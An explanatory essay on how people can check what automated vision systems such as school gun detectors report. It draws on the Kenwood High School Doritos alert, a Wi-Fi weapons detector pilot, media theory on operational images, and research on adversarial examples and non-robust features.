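# Whether people can verify what automated vision systems have detected

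## Four questions a person can ask of a detection

An automated vision system is a computer program that takes in images and reports what they contain. Hospitals use such programs to find tumours in mammograms, police forces use them to find faces in camera footage, and some American school districts use them to find guns in security camera footage. Each report, called a detection, states that something is present in an image. It usually gives a label, such as "firearm", and a score, and often includes a box marking the location. The programs make mistakes, so the organisations that use them commonly have a person, called the reviewer, confirm or reject a detection before they act on it.

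When a reviewer "confirms" a gun detection, they might mean that there is a gun in the picture, or that the program responded to the gun and not to something beside it. Other people may take the reviewer's approval as a sign that the program works well in general, or that the rest of the scene is safe. Looking closely at one picture helps a good deal in checking the first of these claims, but much less in checking the other three.

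### From light to alert

A camera's sensor measures the brightness of light at a few million points, and the camera turns these measurements into a grid of numbers. An ordinary high-definition frame has 1,920 columns and 1,080 rows, with three numbers in each cell (for red, green and blue), or about 6.2 million numbers. The program has only these numbers to work from. A handgun 20 centimetres long, in a view that spans 20 metres from left to right, takes up about 19 of the 1,920 columns. Many systems also shrink the frame before analysing it, to save computing time, and at a third of the original width the gun is about six columns wide.

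The grid then goes into a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple rule to the results (setting the negative ones to zero, for instance) and passes them on. Engineers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They feed the network many images in which people have marked the guns, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the marks. Nobody supplies a definition of a gun, so the finished weights separate marked places from unmarked ones by whatever differences worked in the training images, sometimes including ones that have nothing to do with guns.

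Given a new frame, the network returns a list of candidate boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The score should be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, about nine in ten of the boxes scored 0.9 contain a gun. The operator sets a threshold *t*, and the program raises an alert for every box whose score *s* is at least *t*.

A false alarm is a detection of something that is absent, and a miss is a failure to detect something that is present. Raising *t* reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting eliminates both unless every real gun scores higher than every umbrella, phone and shadow. Counting either kind of error requires comparing detections with the ground truth, meaning the actual facts or the best available record of them. The picture is only sometimes good evidence of the ground truth.

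Organisations handle alerts differently. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the process in one Maryland district, which bought a commercial gun detector called Omnilert in 2023 and by spring 2024 had it running in all its schools, on more than 7,000 existing cameras. Safety staff in the district's central office review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes an earlier review, in which monitoring staff at the company receive the alerts that meet the threshold and decide which ones to pass to the schools. The county allocates $560,000 a year for that service.

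### Truth, basis, soundness, misses

A person faced with an alert from such a system can ask four things about it.

1. **Truth.** Is there a gun? Ground truth settles this, and a reviewer's look at the picture is the usual stand-in for it.
2. **Basis.** What in the input caused the report? This is a fact about the arithmetic: which of the 6.2 million numbers, had they been different, would have brought the score below the threshold.
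3. **Soundness.** Will that basis go on accompanying guns in new images, from other cameras, in other light, with other people in view?
4. **Misses.** What was present that the system did not report?

The box is part of the output, the network's estimate of where the object lies. It does not answer the question of basis, because the pixels that raised the score may lie partly outside it, in an arm, a belt or a stretch of pavement.

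Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a network trained on photographs from shooting ranges gives a higher gun score whenever paper targets are in view. Given a picture of a woman holding a pistol at a range, it reports a gun. The report is true, but paper targets are a useless basis for it. A better network might respond to the outline of a barrel and grip, which is about as good a cue as a camera can supply, and still report a gun when a boy in a school corridor is holding a replica pistol. A reviewer who knew which outline had caused the alert would still not know that the pistol was a replica. Even a network that is right every time it reports a gun might miss every gun carried in a bag.

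People who run these systems do mix up these questions. *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025) reports that Jason Stoddard, who directs school safety in Charles County, Maryland, another Omnilert customer, said his district had not had any false positives. That is a claim about truth, and a system that never raised an alert would have the same record. Stoddard also mentioned contacting parents when the cameras pick out pupils playing with toy weapons, which suggests that he does not count a toy as a false alarm. So even the question of truth requires care about exactly what the label means.

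### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating Doritos with friends. According to the district's timeline, Omnilert issued an alert for review at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a facilitator from the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen said they found only the Doritos bag, which he had put in his pocket.

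Omnilert's monitoring team reviewed the alert before the district's staff saw it. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told Griffin that the team had looked at an image of what appeared to be a firearm and that, because of the resemblance, the image was "verified and forwarded" to the district within seconds. The district's reviewers then cancelled the alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose lawyers later sued the company, gives the same sequence in *Omnilert* and alleges that the company's reviewers "missed the error".

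Two sets of reviewers reached opposite verdicts within about two minutes, but they may not have seen the same material. Mitchell said his team reviewed an image, and that the company then sent the district that image with a short video and the camera's location. A bag that looks like a gun in one frame may no longer look like one once the hand moves, so the video may explain the disagreement. Nobody involved has said that it does, though, and the principal, who opened the video on a phone, still reported the alert.

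People who all know that there was no gun also disagree about what the picture looks like. Mitchell maintained that most people would think they saw a gun even if they knew there was none. Allen, who said that police had shown him the image, told Griffin that it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, The Baltimore Banner reported a week later. The disagreement affects whether the alert counts as an error. The company and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. If the alert meant "here is a gun", it was a false alarm. If it meant "here is something that a person should look at because it resembles a gun", the only ground truth is the opinions of those who have seen the image, and they disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* even doubted that any of the system's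 advertised steps (detection by software, verification by a person, notification) could be faulted if the police also thought the picture looked enough like a gun to send eight cars. That is too generous, because a verification step that passes whatever resembles a gun only checks the resemblance again, and whoever handles the alert next still has to find out whether there is a gun.

At Kenwood the district's reviewers answered that question correctly and quickly, but their answer did not reach the people who acted. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after complaints, found that five people from the school system and ten from the police department had received the notification. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted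 that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, so checking the image more closely may have kept the principal from seeing that others had already checked it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that investigators also found the district loses control over the alert once the police are involved.

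Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. They allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the resource officer without verifying that it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the police. According to the complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet established any of this, although the broad sequence matches the district's published account.

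### What caused the alert

By 7:06, the reviewers had settled whether there was a gun. More than a year later, accounts still differ on why the software had reported one.

In the version that most people heard, the software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Mitchell gave a fuller account, attributing the mistake to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general's office rejected the simpler version. The Banner quotes the office as saying that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". The investigators described an unidentified item near the hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews's summary of the same investigation cites a combination of hand movements, the object's position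 and its reflective properties. In November 2026 the students' lawyers were still writing that the software had flagged the bag.

These descriptions are separate hypotheses, and they predict different things. If the glint of foil in evening light triggered the alert, Allen would not have set it off by holding a phone the same way, but if the position of his hand triggered it, he might have set it off with almost anything. The word "movement" is also ambiguous. A single frame shows position and angle but not movement, so either the software compares frames over time or the investigators used the word to mean a pose.

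A person can't decide between these hypotheses by looking at the picture, because the hand and the bag are in the same place and the person sees both at once. Someone with the frame and the software might be able to decide by painting out the bag, running the network again and noting the new score, then restoring the bag and altering the hand. The Banner's and WMAR's accounts of the investigation describe no such test. Mitchell's explanation seems to describe why the image would fool a person, which may or may not be why it produced a high score.

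The most serious dispute about the alert is whether it was based partly on race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The district answered that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals", and the inspector general's office found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object. This shows what the software is meant to report, but not quite what it responds to. A network with no category for race can still give different scores to the same object in a darker and a lighter hand, because the colours of the hand are part of its input. Davis suggested to WMAR a comparison between a white woman and a Black person, each walking a dog on to the school's grounds. In spirit that is the right kind of test, which would change the person, hold the rest fixed, and be repeated many times.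 The picture from 20 October cannot show whether race affected the alert.

If the inspector general's office is right about the hand, the question of soundness is whether an item protruding from the fingers near the hip is a good sign of a gun. People hold guns that way, but they also hold phones, keys, wallets and folded crisp packets that way, and a school contains far more of those. The figures from the investigation are consistent with a weak cue. Matthews reports that the company's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects led to such a call. Matthews points out that the lawsuit goes too far in treating the second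 figure as a false-alarm rate of more than 99 per cent, since some alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

But the totals don't show which cue the detector responded to. A detector that responds to hands at hips would produce numbers like these, and so would one that recognises gun shapes very well but has a very low threshold. The first would need new training images, and the second a higher *t*. The lawsuit alleges that the software gave the object in the Kenwood alert a 90 per cent probability of being a firearm. If scores like that were common among the forwarded alerts and were accurate probabilities, most of those alerts would have involved real guns. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped this alert, but also an alert for any real gun that scored 0.90.

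### Checking a presence and checking an absence

The reviewers could cancel the alert without learning what else the cameras had in view that evening. The police search is the only thing in the public accounts that bears on whether the system missed any weapons at Kenwood. According to the complaint, police also searched the other three boys and their backpacks and found no weapons. The search covered four people in a district with 7,000 cameras, or 9,500 by the inspector general's count.

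Misses are hard to check with almost any product, because a report that no gun is present is a claim about every place in the frame. A report that a gun is present needs only one instance to prove it, and a box shows the reviewer where to look. A box 60 cells wide and 60 high covers 3,600 of the roughly 2.07 million cells in a high-definition frame, less than a fifth of one per cent. To confirm that the frame contains no gun, the reviewer has to search all of it and establish that a gun at any spot would have been visible. A gun would not be visible under a coat, behind a pillar or at six columns wide.

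The box helps a reviewer confirm an alert more than reject one. A reviewer who looks in the box and sees no gun must still, strictly speaking, establish that no gun is there, though only over a small area. Reviewers usually get around this by identifying the object instead. Someone who can make out a Doritos bag in a hand can reject the alert by saying what the object is, while someone who sees a dark smudge can say only that they don't see a gun. All of this assumes that people can see the reported object or feature once a box directs them to it. They can see a gun in good light, but they may not be able to see a faint sign of disease in a scan.

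When an alert no longer leads people to a particular hand they can see, they have to search to check it. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the events at Kenwood, police went to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, because Omnilert had reportedly detected a gun there. According to the AI Incident Database, officers searched the school while students waited in a supervised area, and found no weapon.

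Without an alert, no one has a reason to check the footage. If the software examined one frame per second from each of 7,000 cameras, it would pass over some 25 million frames an hour without alerting anyone. People therefore tend to discover a miss only when it does harm. A student injured in the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 sued Omnilert in May 2026, Matthews reports, alleging that the system was operating and failed to identify the gunman's pistol before he fired. The suit also argues that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit its product. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations either. If they are true, the company's reviewers could not have caught the miss, because their work starts with an alert. A district that wants to know how often its system misses has to run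 its own test, by having someone carry a replica past the cameras at different distances and in different light and counting the times no alert follows.

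## Images made for machines and not for viewers

At Kenwood High School, several people looked at the picture. Artists and media theorists have argued since the 1980s that this is becoming unusual, because cameras now produce most of their images for computers to process and nobody looks at them. If they are right, many reviewers have no picture to check. But the theorists use "invisible" and related words for several different conditions, and a person who can't see a system's input in one of these senses may still be able to check a good deal about its output.

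### Cameras that report to computers

In *The Vision Machine* (1988), Paul Virilio, a French theorist of war and technology, described "sightless vision", in which a computer connected to a video camera interprets the scene for a machine rather than for a television viewer. He expected factories to use it, and perhaps armies. The vision is sightless because nobody looks at anything, and the system can make a decision without displaying an image. Virilio thought that without a screen, people would have no access to what the machine perceived. His account was mostly a forecast in 1988.

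In the early 2000s, the German filmmaker Harun Farocki made *Eye/Machine*, a three-part video installation, largely from industrial and military footage. He called such footage operational images, which "do not represent an object, but rather are part of an operation" (quoted in Hoel's *Operative Images*, 2018). Hoel also cites the film historian Thomas Elsaesser, who called them "instructions for action".

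Farocki's example was the cruise missile. In a note on the installation, reproduced in a web essay also titled *Operational Images*, he explained that missiles of the 1980s carried a stored image of a landscape and took another in flight, and that software compared the two. Such software slides one picture over the other, scores the match at every position and uses the best match to measure how far the missile has strayed. Nobody needs to look at these operational images while this happens, but both show the ground, so an analyst could lay them side by side and judge whether the software had matched the right valley.

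Farocki also noticed that many operational images have coloured lines drawn on them to illustrate the process of recognition. In *Operational Images*, the American artist Trevor Paglen (2014) pointed out that a machine does not need yellow arrows and green boxes to track a moving object, and that engineers add them to show people what the machine is doing. He found it ironic that Farocki's film consisted of images already adapted for human eyes. Paglen tried to gather newer examples, and after scores of calls and emails to laboratories and companies, he concluded that they rarely made viewable versions any more and that operational images had become "literally invisible".

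The Harun Farocki Institut's *Which Operativity?* replies that the display is more consistent than ironic, because operational images work on several levels and the technical one is only one of them. The gun alerts in Baltimore County support this view. The software may use the four coordinates of a box to crop a frame or follow an object, but it doesn't need the drawn outline. The operation ends when somebody cancels the alert or sends the police, and to do either, that person has to look at a picture with a box on it.

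Paglen widened his claim in *Invisible Images (Your Pictures Are Looking at You)*, an essay that The New Inquiry published in 2016. An invisible image here is a digital file that software can read whether or not a screen ever shows it. His examples include cameras that read number plates or track shoppers through malls, and systems that inspect goods in factories. They also include holiday photographs on Facebook, which people do look at. A writer in Public Seminar (2023) explains this by applying the term to any image whose visual functions for people "are secondary to their mechanical, hidden functions", so that people can see the photograph but not its use.

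Paglen returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *How to See Like a Machine*. In a Dazed interview about the book, he called the images that computers make for other computers "natively invisible to humans". He also discussed AI-generated pictures in social media feeds, where software measures how long each person looks. These pictures are made for people to see, but here too viewers don't notice the measuring.

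### Perception without a viewpoint

In *Platform Seeing* (2019), MacKenzie and Munster moved the discussion from single images to collections. They proposed the word "invisual" for a kind of perception that works through images but is "not of the order of the visual". They call the way this happens in practice "platform seeing", and it is spread over phones, chips, databases and data centres that a few large companies connect. Friends could enjoy a photograph on Facebook while the company used it to train its recognition models, and software might also place it in a collection sorted by subject. The training depends on how the photograph relates to millions of others, which no single photograph shows.

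MacKenzie and Munster argue that nobody can observe all of these operations from any one place. Some are too small to observe because they take place on a camera's chip. In many cameras, each cell of the sensor measures only one colour (half the cells measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue), and software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. If such a sensor has one cell for each pixel, about 4.1 million of the 6.2 million numbers in a high-definition frame are estimates. Other operations are too large to observe because they run across whole databases.

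One of MacKenzie and Munster's examples is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers fed it each board position as an image 19 cells wide and 19 high. MacKenzie and Munster use the word "image" for any grid of numbers, including this one, which no camera took. Invisuality doesn't stop Go players from seeing the position on the board and checking that a move is legal. But they can't see from the board why the program chose that move, because the choice depends on weights learned from a great many positions.

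The media theorist Jussi Parikka took up the term in his book *Operational Images: From the Visual to the Invisual* (2023). His essay "Operational Images: Between Light and Data" appeared the same year in e-flux's *Issue #133*. Parikka extends Farocki's idea back to the nineteenth century, when surveyors began measuring buildings from photographs, which makes operational images much older than computer vision. He also extends it to devices such as lidar, which measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. In a conversation, Agostinho, Engberg-Pedersen and Parikka treat "operations" as the key term, and images as one place where operations happen. This broader scope is more useful to a historian than to a reviewer, because a surveyor's photograph and a network's weights present very different problems for checking a result.

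A laboratory ethnography from 2025 uses "invisibility" more narrowly, for the way image data escapes observation by the system's own developers. This is plausible, since a developer who gave two seconds to each of ten million training images would need almost 700 eight-hour days to see them all. Even then, the developer would not know which differences among the images the network had come to rely on. So the difficulty doesn't come only from companies keeping outsiders away.

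### What escapes sight, and which question it blocks

These authors describe four conditions, often under the same word. The table sets them against the four questions of truth, basis, soundness and misses.

| What people do not see | Example | Question it blocks | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that nobody displays | Camera frames that raised no alert | Misses | Opening a sample of the files |
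| Data from outside the human senses | Radio waves in a doorway | Truth and misses | A search, or a different instrument |
| Relations spread over millions of images | The weights of a trained network | Basis and soundness | Tests on altered images and new ones |
| Systems that their owners keep closed | The unreleased image from Kenwood | Any of the four, for outsiders | Disclosure, or a court order |

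The conditions can overlap. A gun detector on a school's cameras normally involves all of them except data from outside the senses. A model can also use patterns that people do not notice, a difficulty the table leaves out because it arises even when everyone is looking at an ordinary picture.

Secrecy is the condition that people most easily confuse with the others. Paglen's 2014 essay treats secrecy and the lack of viewable images together, as two reasons why the places that produce machine images are "getting darker". But even if a company ended its own secrecy, which it could do in an afternoon, people still could not look through ten million images.

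MacKenzie and Munster doubt that the usual efforts to make the invisible visible suit systems whose operations are spread so widely. They may be right about understanding a platform as a whole, but that doesn't rule out investigating a single detection. An investigator who wanted to paint out the bag at Kenwood and run the network again would need only the frame and the software. Seeing all the training images, chips and data centres would add little. The investigator would learn what mattered in that frame, but not how the network came to work that way.

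### Paglen's argument, premise by premise

The New Inquiry essay contains the fullest argument that machine vision has left human looking behind. Set out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Software can read a digital image without anyone displaying it.
2. Nobody displays most of the images that machines now make and use.
3. The software works on mathematical abstractions that are alien to human perception.
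4. Therefore the concepts that people developed for looking at pictures, such as representation and meaning, mislead them about machine vision.

A machine can read a digital image file without displaying it. Paglen illustrates this well by comparing the file with undeveloped film, which neither a person nor a machine can read. But the file can still be displayed for people, since any laptop can turn the 6.2 million numbers of a frame into colours in a fraction of a second.

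The network may receive a different version of the image from the one the reviewer sees. If gun-detection software shrinks each frame before analysing it, a reviewer who enlarges the original sees more detail than the network received. The extra detail helps the reviewer decide whether there is a gun, but it can also mislead them about what the detection was based on. They may assume it relied on a trigger guard that was lost when the frame was shrunk. An operator can fix this by displaying the shrunken frame as well.

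Paglen offers little evidence that most images go unseen. His evidence in 2014 came from calls and emails, and neither essay contains a count. The claim is still very likely true of security cameras, which produce far more frames than anyone could watch. But these systems choose which images to display, and they display the ones with alerts. The unseen frames are mostly those in which the software reported nothing. The premise therefore gives reason to doubt that people can check for misses, but hardly any reason to doubt that they can check whether an alert is true. The premise doesn't fit the photographs on Facebook. Paglen gives a figure of two billion uploads a day across the company's services, and people took many of these photographs so that others would see them.

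His claim about alien abstractions is the most important of the three, and it needs the most correction. One of his examples is the eigenface, from an older method of face recognition. The method averages a large set of face photographs and then finds the patterns along which faces differ most from that average. It describes any new face *x* as

*x* ≈ *m* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ

where *m* is the average face, each *u* is one of the patterns and each *w* is a number for how much of that pattern the face contains. To recognise someone, the program looks for a stored face with similar values of *w*. Nobody recognises a friend this way. Yet every *u* is a grid of the same size as a photograph, and anyone can put it on a screen as a blurry, ghostly face. Paglen did nearly that himself: the first illustration in his essay is a colourised eigenface called "Winona".

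A trained neural network normally analyzes an image using weights that its training images helped to set, without storing those images. Paglen instead writes that the network's deeper layers compare what they receive with images from the training. If they did, a reviewer could find the stored image that matched and inspect it as the basis of the detection. Because there is normally no such image, correcting Paglen's description strengthens his argument that people have difficulty checking what a detection is based on.

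The abstractions are partly human, because people chose the categories and labelled the training images. Paglen reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified Manet's painting *Olympia* as a burrito, and he remarks that "burrito" is a category one would expect from a youngish person in San Francisco. He wrote in 2016 that networks can't invent their own classes. Newer models that answer in sentences have no fixed list of classes, but they too learned their words from people. Because the labels are human words, someone who doesn't understand the network can still see that *Olympia* is not a burrito and dispute the label.

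So the conclusion holds for only part of what people want to know. Habits formed by looking at pictures mislead people who assume that a box shows what the network responded to. But a detection is a claim that something is present, and that claim can be right or wrong. The system's report to a person is therefore still a representation, however the system produced it.

Paglen calls complaints about wrong labels "easy, but misguided", because an accurate system can do as much harm as an inaccurate one. His example is Vigilant Solutions, a company that supplied number plate readers to police in several Texas localities under contracts signed in January 2016. The local governments gave the company lists of people with unpaid court fees. When a reader recognised a listed plate, an officer stopped the driver, who could either pay on the spot, plus a 25 per cent fee for Vigilant, or go to jail.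 This detection is about as easy to verify as any in computer vision, because the officer can read the plate. Paglen objects to the arrangement itself, and his objection would stand even if every reading were correct. It gives people a reason to ask about more than whether a detection is correct, but it doesn't imply that they can't check.

### A detector with no picture to inspect

All these replies require something to display, which Wi-AI, a weapons detector from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint, does not have. Small sensors near a school's entrances send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and the things they carry change them. Software looks for patterns associated with a weapon, including one in a bag or under a coat, and alerts staff by text message, email or a dashboard. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had the system installed at five doorways in December 2025 (Reese,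 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that the school had switched it off because it repeatedly flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs as weapons.

Detection uses only radio, but CurvePoint (2026) states that the sensors also contain cameras, which the company uses during installation and calibration for "limited model training" and, if a customer asks, to confirm an alert visually. People probably still look at the camera recordings, since these are an obvious way to establish who was in the doorway when the radio signal changed. But the cameras are almost useless for confirming a concealed weapon, because they can show staff which student to stop but not whether there is a gun in the student's backpack.

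Could someone display the radio data instead? Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI to detect concealed handguns using Wi-Fi signals* describes a separate system, WiFireNet, which the Swedish Defence Research Agency presented in October 2026 and which works from a standard measurement called channel state information. A Wi-Fi transmitter spreads its signal over several dozen narrow frequencies and starts each transmission with a pattern that the receiver already knows. The receiver can thus work out how much each frequency weakened on the way and how far its wave shifted. The signal arrives by many routes at once, some straight, some through a bag, some off a wall, and for a frequency *f* the measurement adds them all up:

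*H*(*f*) = *a*₁e^(−2πi*f*τ₁) + *a*₂e^(−2πi*f*τ₂) + …

Each term stands for one route, where *a* is the strength of the signal arriving by that route and τ is its travel time.

This differs from a photograph, where each number records light from one direction and a bag fills a definite patch of the grid. Here the bag, the door frame and the next student in the queue all contribute to every number. A programmer could display the numbers as colours on a screen, but no part of the image would be the bag. Lidar data also comes from outside human vision, but each measurement belongs to a point in space, so software can plot the points and people can recognise a car. Losing the positions of objects is therefore a bigger obstacle to viewing the data than recording something people cannot see.

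The local television station WPXI described Wi-AI as a kind of invisible radar, which may overstate how much detail it can detect. A radar distinguishes objects by when their echoes return, and the smallest distance it can separate this way is *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the range of frequencies in use. WiFireNet uses an older Wi-Fi standard with channels 20 megahertz wide, for which the formula gives 7.5 metres. A modern 160-megahertz channel reduces this to just under a metre, and several antennas can add information about direction. Even so, the Swedish prototype can't locate the weapon on a person, so a reviewer would not even get a box showing where to look.

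Software can draw a picture from Wi-Fi signals. *WiFi-Based Person-Centric Sensing* (Strohmayer, 2025) lists the "abstract, non-intuitive nature" of these signals as one of the obstacles to their use, and provides data for translating them into other forms. A model trained on paired radio and camera recordings might well draw a figure with a dark shape at the hip. But the drawing would show what usually accompanies such signals, so it would be a second detection that needs checking as much as the first.

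And yet people at Hempfield did find out that the detector was unreliable, and their superintendent, Mark Holtzman, could say that its accuracy was "not near 95%". That was the figure the company had been aiming for. Its chief executive, Skip Smith, told Reese that in laboratory tests Wi-AI had identified concealed weapons with 95 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate of 4 per cent. Even those figures would have been hard to live with. Suppose 1,000 students come in one morning, one of them has a gun, and the 4 per cent applies to each student without one. The system would raise about 40 false alarms, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are true, would be

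0.95 / (0.95 + 0.04 × 999) ≈ 0.023

or roughly one in 43. With cameras, a false alarm rate like this is a nuisance that people can clear from a desk, as Omnilert's monitoring staff do. With Wi-AI each alarm means finding a student in a crowd and opening a bag. If everyone arrives within 25 minutes, that is a search every 37 seconds or so.

Accounts of what Wi-AI responds to differ. StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons* describes it as searching for metal objects and making deductions from their shape and material. Smith, asked about 3D-printed guns, told Reese that the company had not tested them but that he was confident the system would find any similar in shape and size to an ordinary gun, which suggests that shape matters more. The binders, steel bottles and battery packs that set off false alarms are not shaped much like guns, but they all normally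 contain metal. This weakly suggests that the system responds mainly to metal, but TechSpot's list is short and nobody has published how often each item set the system off. Someone could test whether metal is the main cue by carrying an empty steel bottle through the door and then a plastic one of the same shape. If it is, the system might miss a plastic gun.

Smith attributed the trouble at Hempfield to "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". This is vague but fits the physics, because moving a door or adding a crowd changes every number the receiver records. Strohmayer likewise lists poor generalisation to new settings among the problems of Wi-Fi sensing. If Smith is right, the cue worked in the laboratory but not in a school entrance, which is a failure of soundness. Customers can't easily test for this. Daniel Castagna, superintendent of the nearby Chartiers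 Valley district, told Reese that he had watched the model get better at telling pens and umbrellas from weapons as students walked by. He could judge that for an umbrella in someone's hand, but for whatever was inside the bags, he could see only that the system's reports had changed.

Misses are even harder to verify. A student who carries a gun past the sensor without setting it off looks like any other student in both the camera footage and the radio data. Only a trial with known weapons would show how often this happens. In late 2025, Smith told StateScoop that nobody independent had yet audited the system. He said he would welcome talks about a review in April 2026, once the system was running. By November the company was describing Hempfield as a testing site and had no date for putting the product into operation.

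The school now relies on OpenGate again, a pair of posts that detect metal on anyone who walks between them. The posts don't give staff an image of what is in the bag either. Castagna, who worked with metal detectors in other districts, said, "Every time it goes off, you have to do some type of search."

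## What a detector can respond to without people noticing

Reviewers of the Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield had no picture to inspect. But reviewers with a clear picture can also overlook what a detector responded to. The pattern may be too faint for people to see. It may be visible, but nobody has learned to connect it with what the detector reports. Or it may be easy to see, such as a line of text in the corner, but nobody suspects that the detector is responding to it.

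### Changes too small to see

Suppose someone alters the numbers that make up an image *x* to get a new image *x*′, under the rule that the total change must stay within a small limit ε:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a distance, such as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If ε is small enough, people can't tell the two images apart. An adversarial example is an altered image of this kind, chosen to make a model give a wrong output, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

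Arithmetic explains a good part of how invisible changes can have such an effect. A colour picture 32 cells wide and 32 high has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A weighted sum of these numbers might use weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Moving every number up or down by 2 at random would typically shift the sum by about 1, because most of the changes cancel. If each number instead moves up by 2 where its weight is positive and down by 2 where it is negative, the sum shifts by 3,072 × 2 × 0.01, or about 61. Anyone who has the weights can work out which way to move each number.

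A model's sensitivity to faint patterns does not show that it relies on them when nobody is tampering, because the sensitivity could be a mere defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the sensitivity is connected with how categories such as dogs and cats differ in ordinary photographs.

They define a feature as any rule *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Let the label *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label, so that the average over all images is positive:

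E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after someone has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps a detector classify ordinary images, but a change too small for people to see can make it indicate the wrong answer. Human eyesight affects this definition only through the choice of ε, the largest change allowed.

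To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They then chose a target label for each training picture and made a small, bounded change to the picture so that the classifier gave that label. They put the altered pictures into a new collection under their target labels. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now called a cat was labelled "cat", although people would still have called it a dog. Ilyas and colleagues trained a fresh classifier on only this new collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

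One collection used random target labels, and another assigned them by a fixed rule that might, for example, label every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. A repeat of the experiment used a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
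| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would score 10 per cent. With random labels, the visible content of the training pictures is unrelated to the label, so the classifier must have got most of its 63.3 per cent from the faint changes. A little may have come from elsewhere, since pushing a picture towards "cat" could also make it look very slightly more like a cat. The fixed rule answers this objection, because if every dog in the collection is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned from visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The classifier trained under the fixed rule scored 43.7 per cent.

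Ordinary photographs therefore contain patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with the correct labels, and a classifier can learn them in normal training. A reviewer who looks at a dog and confirms "dog" has checked that the report is true, but can't tell how much the classifier relied on features the reviewer can see. The experiment doesn't show this either, because it measures what the faint patterns can do alone, not how much they contribute to an ordinary output. The test pictures also came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the patterns might not predict the labels in pictures from a different camera.

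In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a related doubt, reasoning that a truly informative feature should help a network however it learns. They trained networks on collections containing only robust or only non-robust features, using several methods, including some that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, whatever the method. For non-robust features, the figure fell as low as 31 per cent, and to 13 per cent on a harder collection. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. This counts against the idea that networks have discovered deep facts about the objects they recognise, such as dogs. It doesn't help a reviewer much, because detectors commonly learn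 from labelled examples, and non-robust features work well under that method.

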